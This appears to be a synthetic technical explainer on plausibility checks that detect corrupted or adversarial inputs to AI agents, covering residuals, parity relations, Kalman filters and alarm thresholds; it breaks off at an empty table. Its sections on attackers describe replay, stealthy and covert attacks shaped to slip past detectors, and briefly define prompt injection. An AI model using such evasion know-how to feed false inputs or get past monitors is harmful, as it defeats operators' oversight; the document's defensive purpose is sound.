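# Model-based plausibility checks for catching corrupted or adversarial inputs to AI agents

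## What a plausibility check is and which inputs it guards against

A plausibility check tests whether the information reaching an AI agent agrees with an explicit model of how the world behaves. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as steering a robot or querying a database, and it chooses them based on reports from its sensors and software tools. These reports can be wrong because a part has broken or someone has tampered with them. If a report differs too much from the model's prediction, the check raises an alarm, ideally before the agent acts.

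*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), a study of language-model agents that analyse data, gives an example. A user asks an agent which store had the highest revenue, and the agent calls a tool that reads the sales table. The correct result is Store B, with $450,000, but the agent receives Store A, with $450,000. The reply has no error message, is in the usual format, and gives a plausible amount. The sales table is still correct, but an agent that accepts the reply without checking it will name the wrong store.

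A plausibility check can catch this error by using a known relation between the reply and other data: a store's revenue equals the sum of its rows in the sales table. Store A's rows add up to less than $450,000, so the name and the amount do not belong together. A range check would miss the error because $450,000 is a reasonable amount on its own.

### Where the check sits

An agent works in a loop. It receives an input, which is anything it acts on, such as a sensor reading or the result of a tool call. It uses the input to update its beliefs about the situation, then picks an action. The action changes something in the world, and the next input arrives. A plausibility check belongs between the input and the action, preferably before the agent updates its beliefs, because a false belief can spoil many later actions as well as the next one.

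Control engineers use much the same loop to describe a machine or an industrial plant, with a controller in place of the agent. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) analyses a version in which the detector sits beside the controller and has access to the same data: the measurements as they arrive over the network and the commands as the controller issued them. If someone alters a measurement or a command in transit, the detector has no record of what the sensor originally sent or what the plant received. It can detect tampering only through a mismatch between the commands and the measurements that should follow from them. For example, after a robot is commanded to drive half a metre towards a wall, its sensors should show the wall half a metre closer.

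### Residuals, alarms and the two ways to be wrong

The expectation about the wall comes from a world model, an explicit account of how the world behaves that predicts the next input. It can be an equation of motion, a bookkeeping rule like the one about revenue, or a neural network that has learned from past data what usually comes next. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes a very simple model for cars that radio their position and speed to one another, in which the distance between two successive positions should match the reported speed. Suppose a car reports a speed of 30 metres per second and then, one second later, a position 80 metres further on. The model predicts that the car will move about 30 metres, so the new position is about 50 metres beyond the prediction.

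Those 50 metres are the residual. Writing $y$ for the input and $\hat{y}$ for the prediction,

$$r = y - \hat{y}.$$

A residual can also be the amount by which several inputs fail to satisfy a relation that should hold among them, as with the revenue total and its rows. Ideally, the residual is zero when nothing is wrong (*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, 2019). In practice, sensors are noisy and every model leaves something out, so small residuals are common. The designer therefore picks a threshold $\tau$, and the check raises an alarm only when $|r| > \tau$.

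A check can fail by raising an alarm on a sound input (a false alarm) or by raising none on a corrupted one (a missed detection). These definitions are imprecise because errors vary in size and a trivial one doesn't warrant an alarm. *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1978), a NASA report on aircraft instruments, therefore set the size of error that mattered for each type of instrument. Failing to notice an error larger than that counted as a missed detection, and raising an alarm when any error was less than half that size counted as a false alarm. Between those two sizes, either result was acceptable.

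An alarm alone doesn't show which input to distrust. If two thermometers disagree by ten degrees, at least one is wrong, but it could be either. Identifying the faulty input is called isolation, which the International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* lists as a separate step after detection.

When a plausibility check raises no alarm, the input may still be false, because the check shows only that the model cannot rule it out. *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020), a university course text, gives the example of a circuit with a battery, a switch and a lamp, in which the switch can stick open or closed and the lamp can break. When the switch is set to open, a lit lamp has only one explanation, which is that the switch is stuck closed. A dark lamp is consistent with a healthy circuit, but also with a switch stuck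 open, a broken lamp, or a broken lamp combined with either switch fault.

### Origins in aircraft and industrial plants

This vocabulary comes from fault diagnosis, the branch of control engineering that looks for broken parts in running machines. Nyberg and Frisk date the first research on model-based diagnosis to the early 1970s, with chemical plants and aerospace among the earliest applications. Until then, the usual practice was limit checking, in which an alarm sounds when a reading leaves its normal range. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, grants that limit checks are simple and reliable, but they react only after a large sudden fault or a small one that has been growing for a long time. A model can do better because it narrows the range for the current conditions. For example, a speed of 50 metres per second is possible for a car but implausible in a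 traffic jam.

Safety-critical machines also relied on fitting three sensors of the same type and settling disagreements by majority vote. Deckert and colleagues wanted to remove the third sensor on NASA's F-8, a test aircraft in which a digital computer carried the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, because it cost money to buy and maintain and did little except vote. They kept two sensors of each type and treated disagreement within a pair as a sign of a fault. To decide which sensor was wrong, they used physical relationships between different measurements. For example, altitude has to agree with vertical acceleration added up over time, so accelerometer readings can help show which altimeter is wrong. Deckert later described a successful flight-test programme for the algorithm in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*.

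Redundancy means having more than one way to learn the same fact. Engineers call it analytic redundancy when one of those ways uses a mathematical model. The idea also applies to software agents because they often have no second copy of a data source but can easily test relations among the data they already have.

### From broken sensors to attackers

Fault diagnosis developed around parts that fail by accident. An attacker chooses the error, and how dangerous that error can be depends on the attacker's capabilities. Teixeira and colleagues grade attackers on three scales: what they know about the system beforehand, which data they can read, and which data they can alter. With accidental faults at the bottom, these scales give a rough ordering of the sources of corruption.

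Random faults are the easiest for a plausibility check to catch because nobody has shaped them to fit the model. Van der Heijden and colleagues mention a broken heat sensor that makes a car broadcast a temperature of −50 degrees Celsius. For data tools, Tao and Yin list unit-conversion bugs and values bound to the wrong label among the mistakes that could produce a reply like the one about Store A. An accidental error can still look plausible, though, as when labels are swapped.

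Gradual drift is equally unintentional but harder to catch, because each reading differs only slightly from the last and the error may stay below the threshold for a long time. Drift can also affect two sensors at once. Deckert and colleagues worried that heat could shift both instruments of a pair mounted in the same part of the aircraft, so that the two would agree but both be wrong. Their remedy was to run the comparisons with other types of instrument at regular intervals, even when the pair agreed.

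The next kind of attacker is unaware of the check. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe a driver who broadcasts a false traffic jam so that other cars leave the road free. The driver chooses the lie for its effect, so whether a check catches it depends on how far it happens to differ from what the model predicts. An attacker who knows little can still do harm with a replay attack, which involves recording genuine readings and playing them back while interfering with the real process. Teixeira and colleagues point out that this requires no knowledge of the system model, only the ability to read and overwrite the data. The replayed readings look normal because they were recorded during normal operation. An attacker can therefore make up for limited knowledge of the system with more control over its data, and vice versa.

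An attacker who knows the world model and the threshold can shape false inputs to pass the check. If a check rejects any claimed speed above a certain limit, van der Heijden and colleagues note, the attacker can claim a speed just below it. Lowering the limit is not an easy fix, because the check would then flag honest drivers who speed. The knowledge an attacker needs may not be secret. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) discusses a scheme in which vehicles share one database of plausibility rules, so a malicious vehicle can compose messages that satisfy every rule. A stealthy attack is a manipulation that does harm without raising more alarms than normal operation does. The check still limits how far such an attacker can falsify the inputs, but how much harm the attacker can do within that limit varies from system to system.

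The strongest attacker knows the model and controls every input. No genuine reading is left to contradict the false ones, so the attacker can present a false but consistent picture of the world. An attacker who controls every input without knowing the model is weaker, because readings invented blindly may contradict one another. The closest counterpart in control engineering is the covert attack, in which the attacker alters the commands and also edits the sensor readings to hide the consequences. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack is provably undetectable when the attacker knows the whole system. Much of the research it reviews assumes that degree of knowledge as a worst case, but real attackers may know only part of the system, or nothing about it.

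The same check can guard against several of these sources because it tests the input regardless of motive. Van der Heijden and colleagues make this point about vehicle networks, where the detector sorts messages into correct and incorrect, and both a faulty car and a malicious one can send incorrect messages. The operator therefore cannot tell from an alarm whether to call a repair technician or the security team. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) adds that a single implausible message most likely does not establish misbehaviour, and that a pattern of them over time is better evidence.

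### How it differs from other defences

Authentication establishes who sent an input and whether anyone altered it on the way, usually with a digital signature. A European telecommunications standard quoted in the 2022 survey distinguishes plausibility checks from authentication by defining the checks as "non-cryptographic measures" for judging how likely received data is to be correct.

Instruction screening is a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language-model agent will read, such as an order on a web page to forward the user's email. The screening searches incoming text for these instructions.

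Robust training exposes an agent to noisy or altered inputs while it learns, so that it still behaves well when it meets them later. It does not flag or remove bad inputs. Passive fault tolerance is a related idea in control engineering, which Nyberg and Frisk describe as a single controller that performs satisfactorily despite faults, as long as the faults are limited in size.

Now suppose the wrong answer about the stores came from an attacker who had broken into the company's reporting tool. The reply comes from the right server with a valid signature, so it passes authentication. It contains only a store's name and an amount of money, so a screen for hidden instructions finds nothing. Tao and Yin distinguish their case from prompt injection because the false reply changes the agent's evidence without giving it instructions or changing its task. Robust training probably offers little help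 either, since replacing one store's name with another is not a small error.

Cars have the same weakness. Van der Heijden and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can lock a car's signing key inside a tamper-resistant chip, but the chip will sign any message the car's software passes to it, and the software relies on the sensors. Someone who tampers with a sensor can therefore get a false message validly signed. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) note that authentication and encryption do not check whether measurements are compatible with the underlying physical process. They add that these methods also fail against insiders with authorized network access, citing the Maroochy Water Breach, an attack on an Australian sewage system.

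Plausibility checks also miss some attacks that other defenses should catch. An impostor who sends a believable temperature will pass a plausibility check, so authentication should stop the message. If a product page has accurate prices but also contains a planted instruction to the agent, a check on the prices will not raise an alarm, and instruction screening should catch the instruction.

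## Building a model of what to expect and measuring the mismatch

A plausibility check must measure how badly an input fits the model before it can raise an alarm. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divide fault detection into two stages: generating this measure, called the residual, and deciding what it means. They argue that a well-chosen residual can make the whole system tolerant of modelling errors. Chow's earlier thesis, *Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980), sorts the relations available for computing residuals into those among readings taken at one moment and those linking readings and commands at different times.

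### Relations that hold at a single moment

The simplest model is an equation that a set of numbers must satisfy. A bank account's closing balance equals its opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals, so the residual is

$$r = \text{closing} - (\text{opening} + \text{deposits} - \text{withdrawals}).$$

An account that opens at \$1,000, takes in \$400 and pays out \$250 should close at \$1,150. If a tool returns a closing balance of \$1,510, the residual is \$360. At least one of the four numbers is wrong, but the equation doesn't show which.

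Chemical plants use the same arithmetic for material, since what flows into a junction must flow out. The check only works if the plant has more meters than it needs to calculate the flows. Where one pipe splits into two, any two meters are enough to calculate all three flows, so a third is needed to check the result.

Chow gives the general form. Suppose the readings $y$ depend on the true condition of the system, called its state $x$, through $y = Cx$, where the matrix $C$ describes what each sensor measures. The designer looks for a set of weights $W$ with $WC = 0$. Then

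$$r = Wy = WCx = 0$$

whatever the state is, so the check works without anyone knowing the true state. For example, four accelerometers that measure motion in three-dimensional space give one more reading than the three directions require, and a fixed weighted sum of the four should always be zero.

Real meters are noisy, so a balance rarely closes exactly. Chemical engineers have dealt with this since the early 1960s by data reconciliation, which adjusts the readings until they balance while changing them as little as possible. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of meter $i$'s error, the procedure finds the adjusted values $\hat{y}_i$ that satisfy the balance and minimise

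$$\sum_i \left(\frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose the inflow meter reads 100 and the two outflow meters read 61 and 45, so measured outflow exceeds measured inflow by 6 units. The inflow meter and the first outflow meter have a standard deviation of 1, and the second outflow meter has a standard deviation of 2. The best correction balances the flows while minimizing the sum of the squared changes, each divided by its meter's variance. It raises the inflow to 101 and lowers the outflows to 60 and 41, changing the least accurate meter most. The minimized sum is $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$, which equals the squared imbalance, 36, divided by the variance that noise alone would give the imbalance, $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$. The size of the correction, measured by this sum, therefore also measures how implausible the readings are.

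Reconciliation assumes the errors are random noise. If the inflow meter had failed and was reading 6 units low, the same calculation would leave the inflow 5 units too low and make two correct outflow readings wrong. Engineers therefore look for large errors before they trust the adjusted values.

A balance can also fail when every meter is correct, because of a leak, a tank that is filling up, or readings taken at different times. Software agents can have the timing problem too. If an agent fetches a sales total at noon and the individual sales five minutes later, any sale made in between will produce a residual.

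Chow lists two disadvantages of single-moment relations. They require many overlapping sensors, and they cannot reveal a failed actuator (a motor, valve or other part that carries out commands) because the commands don't appear in the equation.

### Relations over several time steps

Comparing readings across time gets around both problems. Chow's basic example links a vehicle's speed $v$ to its acceleration $a$. Over a time step of length $T$, the speed should change by $Ta$, so

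$$r(k+1) = v(k+1) - v(k) - T\,a(k).$$

If the speed is 20 metres per second and the accelerometer reads 2 metres per second squared, the speed one second later should be 22. A speed reading of 27 leaves a residual of 5. The two instruments measure different quantities, but the equation makes it possible to check one against the other.

A second example brings in the command. Let $u$ be the commanded engine force divided by the vehicle's mass, and let $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, account for friction and drag. Then

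$$r(k+1) = v(k+1) - \alpha v(k) - T\,u(k).$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a speed of 20 and a command of 3, the next speed should be 21. If the speedometer reads 18, either it is wrong or the engine did not respond.

Engineers call relations like these parity relations. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, define one as a weighted combination of present and past readings and commands that equals zero as long as nothing in the system has changed. They start from a model of how the state evolves,

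$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), \qquad y(k) = Cx(k),$$

where $A$ describes what the system does on its own and $B$ what the commands do to it. Now stack the last $p+1$ readings into one long vector $Y$ and the commands from the same period into $U$. The model gives

$$Y = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{p} \end{bmatrix} x(k-p) + HU,$$

where $H$ contains the effect of each command on each later reading. Call the tall matrix $O$. The designer chooses weights $W$ with $WO = 0$, and the unknown starting state drops out:

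$$r = W(Y - HU).$$

When $p = 0$, this reduces to the single-moment relation. *Replay Attack Detection Based on Parity Space Method for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses the same formula in a detector that checks for a change in the residual's average or spread.

For an object moving at constant speed, three position readings are enough:

$$r = y(k) - 2y(k-1) + y(k-2).$$

For an object moving at constant speed, the first position minus twice the second plus the third should be zero. Readings of 10, 12 and 14 metres give a residual of zero, and 10, 12 and 17 give 3. If the agent had ordered the object to move one metre per step faster after the second reading, the correct third position would be 15, and subtracting the command's effect would bring the residual back to zero. Chow shows that a self-test of this kind exists for any single sensor in a linear system, given enough consecutive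 readings. However, a sensor that has always read 5 metres too far passes the test, because the error cancels: $5 - 10 + 5 = 0$.

How long a fault stays visible depends on how the designer uses the relation. Chow derives three residuals from the speed equation. The direct one compares each speed with the previous measured speed, as above. The open-loop one takes a single speed reading at the start, predicts every later speed by adding up accelerations, and compares the prediction with the speedometer. The closed-loop one does the same but moves its prediction part of the way towards each new speed reading. If $\hat{v}$ is the predicted speed and $h$ is a number between 0 and 1,

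$$\hat{v}(k+1) = \hat{v}(k) + T\,a(k) + h\,r(k), \qquad r(k) = v(k) - \hat{v}(k).$$

With $T = 1$, $h = 0.5$ and no noise, two sudden faults produce these residuals over the first four steps on which they have an effect:

| Residual | Speedometer starts reading 8 too high | Accelerometer starts reading 1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Open-loop | 8, 8, 8, 8 | −1, −2, −3, −4 |
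| Closed-loop | 8, 4, 2, 1 | −1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.88 |

A check that uses the direct residual has only one chance to catch the speedometer fault. In the open-loop residual, the fault's effect persists, but the accelerometer's noise also accumulates, so the designer has to restart the prediction periodically from a new reading. The closed-loop residual keeps the noise bounded, but the fault's effect fades over time.

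A designer often has more relations than the check needs and should prefer the ones known most accurately. Chow credits this idea to Deckert and colleagues' work on aircraft sensors. An aircraft's speed and acceleration are related by definition, since acceleration is the rate at which speed changes. They are also related through aerodynamics, since the air's force on the aircraft depends on its speed. Engineers know the aerodynamic relation only from measurements, and it can be rather inaccurate. Those inaccuracies don't affect a residual built on the definition.

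Chow and Willsky turned this preference into an optimisation problem: find the relation whose residual is smallest in the worst case, across all the values that the model's uncertain parameters might take. Chow and colleagues replaced it with an easier calculation. They write down a finite list of plausible versions of the model and, for each version $i$, a matrix $Z_i$ whose columns span the patterns that healthy readings can form. They then look for a set of relations $G$ that minimises

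$$\sum_i \lVert Z_i^{\top} G \rVert^2 ,$$

so that healthy readings give small residuals whichever version is true. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, solves this and ranks the relations from most to least robust. The top of the ranking isn't always the best choice. Chow and colleagues point out that a less robust relation can still be worth having if it reacts very strongly to one particular failure.

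*Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) applies parity relations to the accelerator cavities of an X-ray laser in Germany. Because even a robust relation leaves small residuals, it uses a statistical test to decide whether a residual differs significantly from zero. For this test, the designer has to know how large a residual to expect when nothing is wrong.

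### Predict, compare, correct

An observer is a copy of the model that runs alongside the real system and estimates its state. At each step it predicts the next reading, compares the prediction with the reading that arrives, and uses the difference to correct its estimate. Chow's closed-loop residual comes from a small observer. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use the general form, which in the notation above is

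$$r(k) = y(k) - C\hat{x}(k), \qquad \hat{x}(k+1) = A\hat{x}(k) + Bu(k) + L\,r(k).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the predicted state, and the gain $L$ sets how much each residual changes it. A higher gain makes the prediction follow the sensor more closely and rely less on the model.

The Kalman filter is an observer that calculates the best gain from the amount of noise in the process and in the sensors. It also keeps track of its own uncertainty. If $P$ is the covariance of the prediction error (the variance, when there is only one quantity) and $R$ is that of the sensor noise, the residual of a healthy system has covariance

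$$\Sigma = CPC^{\top} + R.$$

The two terms reflect the two innocent reasons for a mismatch, an imperfect prediction and a noisy sensor. Dividing by $\Sigma$ puts every residual on a common scale:

$$z = r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r.$$

With one sensor, this is the squared residual divided by its variance. On sound data, the average score equals the number of sensors.

For example, the filter might track the water level in a tank with irregular use. The level changes at each step by a random amount with variance 1, and the sensor's noise has variance 2. Once the filter has settled, the error in each prediction has variance $P = 2$. The gain is $2/(2+2) = 0.5$, so the filter moves its estimate halfway towards each reading. This halves the error variance to 1, and the next random change brings it back to 2. The residual's variance is $2 + 2 = 4$, so its standard deviation is 2.

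Suppose the filter predicts a level of 50 and the sensor reports 57. The residual is 7, or 3.5 standard deviations, and the score is $49/4 = 12.25$, about twelve times the average for uncorrupted readings. Whether that should raise an alarm depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. In a noisier system, where residuals had a standard deviation of 7, the same residual would give a score of 1.

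The reading should be tested before the filter uses it to correct its estimate. Otherwise, the false reading moves the estimate to 53.5. If the true level is still 50 and the next reading is a correct 50, the residual will be −3.5, and the correct reading will look suspicious because of the false one before it.

With several sensors, the score also accounts for which errors normally occur together. Suppose two residuals each have variance 4 and tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 3. If both equal 2, the score is about 1.1. If one is 2 and the other is −2, the score is 8, even though separate range checks on the size of each residual would treat the two cases alike.

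Observers and parity relations have more in common than the formulas suggest. According to *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026), every observer-based residual can be written as

$$r = R_f(\hat{M}y - \hat{N}u),$$

where $\hat{M}$ and $\hat{N}$ come from the model and $R_f$ is a stable filter that the designer is free to choose. So an observer, like a parity relation, compares what came out of the system with what went in. The practical difference is memory: a parity relation uses a fixed window of recent data, whereas an observer carries forward a trace of everything it has received.

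*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) gives formulas for building an observer directly from parity relations, including for nonlinear systems. It also requires the residual to settle at the actual size of the fault. The designer can still make the observer respond as quickly as desired to a sudden constant error, but the requirement restricts the choice of response speed for a steadily growing error.

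### Where the model comes from

All these formulas start from an existing model, which can consist of equations derived from physics, rules written by hand, or patterns learned from past data.

Engineers can write physical equations before the system has produced any data, and the equations also cover conditions that have never occurred, as long as the physics still holds. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2008), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of ways to spot drifting instruments in power plants, notes that physical models take substantial engineering time and that no accurate ones exist for some processes, such as complex chemical reactions. It adds that plants depart from their design as they age, and that the equations are usually not sensitive enough to detect slight changes.

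A mistake in an equation adds a persistent error to the residual, and the size of that error depends on the operating conditions. If the true friction factor in Chow's vehicle model is 0.88 but the designer used 0.90, a healthy vehicle produces a residual of −0.4 at a speed of 20 and −0.8 at a speed of 40. Averaging over time removes noise but not this error, so a test that accumulates small residuals will eventually raise a false alarm.

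Hand-written rules take few resources, and some are exact. The bank balance has to agree to the cent, so even a one-cent residual is significant. But each rule covers only the relation it describes. If someone swaps the names on two deposits of different sizes, the account still balances. When a rule is wrong, its error also tends to change abruptly from case to case. If the balance rule omits bank fees, it will fit most accounts perfectly but produce a false residual on every account that paid one.

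A learned model can pick up relations that nobody thought to write down. The NRC study mainly examines kernel regression, which stores sets of readings from normal operation. When a new set arrives, the method gives each stored set $X_i$ a weight $w_i$ according to how closely it resembles the new one, and predicts the weighted average:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i w_i X_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In one test, engineers kept 500 of 30,000 sets of sensor readings as the model's memory. Each set came from three sensors measuring the water level in the same vessel. Researchers have since trained neural networks to make similar predictions for robots and game-playing agents.

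The model depends on past conditions, and its accuracy fell significantly when the engineers tested it on data from lower reactor power than it had been trained on. An unfamiliar but healthy situation can therefore produce the same large residual as a broken sensor. The engineers recommend a separate reliability score, which drops to zero when the readings fall outside the range of the training data and otherwise depends on the distance to the most similar stored example. When the score is low, the residual is weak evidence for or against a fault.

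Hybrid models combine the two approaches. A learned part corrects the equations in familiar conditions, and the model relies on the equations in new ones. Hybrid models still require accurate equations, and the study reports that the nuclear industry was not testing such models at the time.

### Accounting for actions and uncertainty

Whatever its source, the model has to include the agent's own actions. Suppose a designer leaves the engine command out of Chow's vehicle equation. At a speed of 20, the model predicts that drag will slow the vehicle to 18. But the agent has commanded an acceleration of 3, so the speedometer correctly reads 21, and the check finds a residual of 3 even though nothing is wrong. The designer could raise the threshold to tolerate every command the agent might give, but then the check would also miss real faults of the same size.

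A software agent's actions are the changes it makes to files and records. If it adds a \$500 order to a database, the order total should rise by \$500. A model that leaves out the agent's own entry will flag the correct new total as an error and accept the old one as normal.

The designer also has to know how uncertain the model is. In the water-level example, a residual of 7 scored 12.25 because the designer believed that residuals had a standard deviation of 2. If the true figure is 4, the score should be about 3.1, and the check will raise many more false alarms than planned. Overstating the uncertainty reduces false alarms but hides real faults. According to the NRC study, relying on this kind of monitoring to postpone instrument calibrations is pointless if nobody knows how uncertain the predictions are.

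When the model is a set of equations with known noise, the Kalman filter calculates the uncertainty. For learned models, the designer has to estimate it, and the study uses two methods. One derives a formula from the model's structure. The other, a Monte Carlo method, rebuilds the model many times from random samples of the training data and measures how much the predictions vary. The designer can test either estimate on new, uncorrupted data, where an interval meant to contain 95% of the residuals should contain at least that many.

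A few bad training examples can ruin these estimates. For a case study in the third volume of the NRC's *Technical Review*, the engineers added large errors to 30 of the 30,000 training examples for the level sensors. The Monte Carlo intervals for one sensor then contained 26% of its residuals, down from nearly all of them. The formula's intervals still contained all the residuals but were two to ten times wider, which would let larger faults through. A model with nine sensors of several types held up better, keeping its coverage above 95%. The engineers advise having a person review the training data in addition to running automatic checks.

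### When an input helps to predict itself

A prediction is of little use as a check if it depends only on the input being checked. The observer in the water-level example has this weakness because each reading moves the next prediction halfway towards that reading.

Suppose the sensor starts to drift upwards by 0.1 units per step. The first drifted reading adds 0.1 to the residual on average. The filter takes this for a real rise in the water and moves its estimate up by half of it, so the next residual contains the remaining 0.05 plus a new 0.1. For a drift of $d$ per step, the average residual follows

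$$\bar{r}(k+1) = 0.5\,\bar{r}(k) + d,$$

which levels off at $2d$, or 0.2 units. That is a tenth of the residual's normal standard deviation. After 100 steps the sensor reads 10 units too high and the filter's estimate is 9.8 units too high, yet the average residual is no larger than it was after ten steps. An attacker who knows the gain can exploit the same feedback on purpose.

Cutting the feedback doesn't solve the problem here. An open-loop prediction would stay at the starting level, while the true level typically moves by about 10 units over 100 steps. A single sensor therefore gives little basis for distinguishing a drift of that size from a real change in the water. A second, reliable sensor makes the difference obvious. If it has the same noise, the gap between the two readings normally has variance $2 + 2 = 4$, so a gap of 10 scores $100/4 = 25$.

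Learned models can have the same flaw. The kernel regression in the NRC study takes in all the readings, including the one under test, and predicts a corrected value for each. The engineers measured how far each prediction followed its own sensor by adding an artificial drift. If a drift of size $\Delta$ moves the prediction by $S\Delta$, the residual contains only

$$r = \Delta(1 - S).$$

The residual contains a fraction $1 - S$ of a sensor's drift, from all of it at $S = 0$ to none at $S = 1$. For the three level sensors, $S$ was 0.43, 0.47 and 0.71, even though the model was properly trained on clean data and each sensor had two others to compare with. At $S = 0.71$, only 29% of a drift reaches the residual. If the alarm threshold is a residual of 1%, that sensor has to drift by about 3.5% before the check raises an alarm.

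The designer can leave the tested sensor out and predict its value from the others. This removes the direct feedback, but the prediction then depends entirely on the remaining inputs, and a fault in one of them will distort it. The study's term for this effect is spillover. In the level-sensor model, a drift in one sensor shifted the predictions for the others by roughly 30% of the drift, enough to make working sensors look faulty.

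Retraining can reintroduce the feedback more slowly. If operators regularly update a learned model with recent data, unnoticed drift becomes part of the model's baseline. The NRC study therefore advises retraining only after someone has investigated why the old model no longer fits.

Extra sources help only if they can fail independently. Deckert and colleagues raised this concern about paired instruments in the same part of an aircraft. If a software agent checks a sales total by asking a second tool that reads the same corrupted table, the residual will be zero and the check will miss the corruption.

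## Setting the alarm threshold

In the water-level example, a reading 7 units above the prediction had a score of 12.25. If the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), about one in 2,150 uncorrupted readings scores at least that high. An operator who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 readings would set the threshold below 12.25 and catch this reading. Reducing the false alarm rate to one per 10,000 would raise the threshold above 12.25 and let the reading through.

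### Testing one input at a time

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold:

$$z = r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r > \tau.$$

Engineers call this the chi-squared test because, with Gaussian noise, the scores of sound inputs follow the chi-squared distribution. The shape of that distribution depends only on the number of measurements, $m$. Murguia and Ruths therefore choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $A$ and calculate the score that sound inputs exceed with probability $A$. With two measurements the formula is short:

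$$A = e^{-\tau/2}, \qquad \tau = -2\ln A.$$

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step needs a threshold of 9.21, and one false alarm per 100,000 steps needs 23.03. The square root of a score is the size of the residual in standard units, or multiples of its normal spread. The largest residual that goes unnoticed therefore grows from 3.03 to 4.80 standard units, an increase of only 58% for a thousandfold cut in false alarms. The increase is small because very large errors are extremely rare in Gaussian noise.

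The higher threshold reduces detection more when the corruption is moderate. Suppose a fault shifts the residual by 4 standard units. Noise then pushes some faulty readings above the threshold and others below it. The test catches about 87% of the faulty readings at a threshold of 9.21 but only about 25% at 23.03.

The low false-alarm rate also depends on $\Sigma$ being accurate. If the true standard deviations are twice what the designer assumed, a threshold meant to give one false alarm per 100,000 steps gives one per 18 steps.

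### Adding up small excesses

A test on single inputs ignores a residual that is slightly too large many times in a row. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the scores and subtracts a fixed allowance $b$ at each step:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b).$$

The total starts at zero and can't go below it. When it exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the check raises an alarm and resets the total to zero.

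With two measurements, $b = 3$ and $\tau = 8$ give about one false alarm per 100 steps, the same rate as a single-step threshold of 9.21. Suppose three inputs in a row score 6, 5 and 7. None of them would trigger the single-step test, but the CUSUM total rises to 3, 5 and then 9, which exceeds $\tau$ and triggers an alarm on the third input.

The allowance $b$ has to be larger than the average score of sound inputs, which equals the number of measurements $m$. Otherwise the total keeps climbing and eventually passes any threshold, even when nothing is wrong. Murguia and Ruths showed this in a simulated chemical reactor with three measurements. The total stayed bounded when $b$ was 5% above 3 and grew without limit when $b$ was 5% below 3.

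The gap between $b$ and $m$ is also the margin for error in the model. If the noise variance in the reactor were 10% larger than the designer assumed, sound inputs would score 3.3 on average, and a CUSUM with $b = 3.15$ would repeatedly raise false alarms.

A larger allowance makes the check less sensitive to small faults. A lasting shift of $\delta$ standard units raises the average score from $m$ to $m + \delta^2$, so the total climbs steadily only if $\delta^2$ exceeds $b - m$. In the reactor, this requires a shift of more than about 0.4 standard units when $b = 3.15$ and more than 1.7 when $b = 6$.

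Once the designer has chosen $b$, the threshold follows from the false-alarm rate. No exact formula connects the two, so Murguia and Ruths approximate the running total with a Markov chain, a process that jumps between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. They proceed as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to $\tau$ into $N$ small intervals, and treat everything above $\tau$ as a final "alarm" state.
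2. Use the chi-squared distribution to calculate the probability of moving from each interval to every other interval in one step. Put these probabilities in a matrix $R$, leaving out the alarm state.
3. Calculate $\mu = (I - R)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Each entry of $\mu$ is the expected number of steps to an alarm from one of the intervals.
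4. Take the first entry, which belongs to a total of zero. It is the average run length, the mean number of steps between false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is 1 divided by it.
5. Adjust $\tau$ and repeat until the rate matches the target.

For the reactor with $b = 3.15$, this method gave a threshold of 3.96 for a 10% false-alarm rate and 12.32 for a 2% rate. The simulated rates were 9.0% and 1.96%. The approximation was less accurate at a target of 25%, where the simulated rate was 20.4%.

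### How long detection takes

Factories have long used a version of CUSUM that adds up the residuals themselves instead of their squared scores. It keeps one total for upward shifts,

$$C_k = \max(0,\; C_{k-1} + r_k/\sigma - k_0),$$

and a matching total for downward shifts. Here $\sigma$ is the residual's standard deviation and $k_0$ is the allowance. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting $k_0$ to half the shift that the designer wants to detect quickly.

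With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, this CUSUM raises one false alarm per 465 steps on average. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart* uses this example. The table compares the CUSUM with a single-step test that has the same false-alarm rate, assuming Gaussian noise and a sudden, lasting shift. Step 1 is the first corrupted input.

| Shift in the residual, in standard deviations | Average steps to alarm, single-step test | Average steps to alarm, CUSUM |
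|---|---|---|
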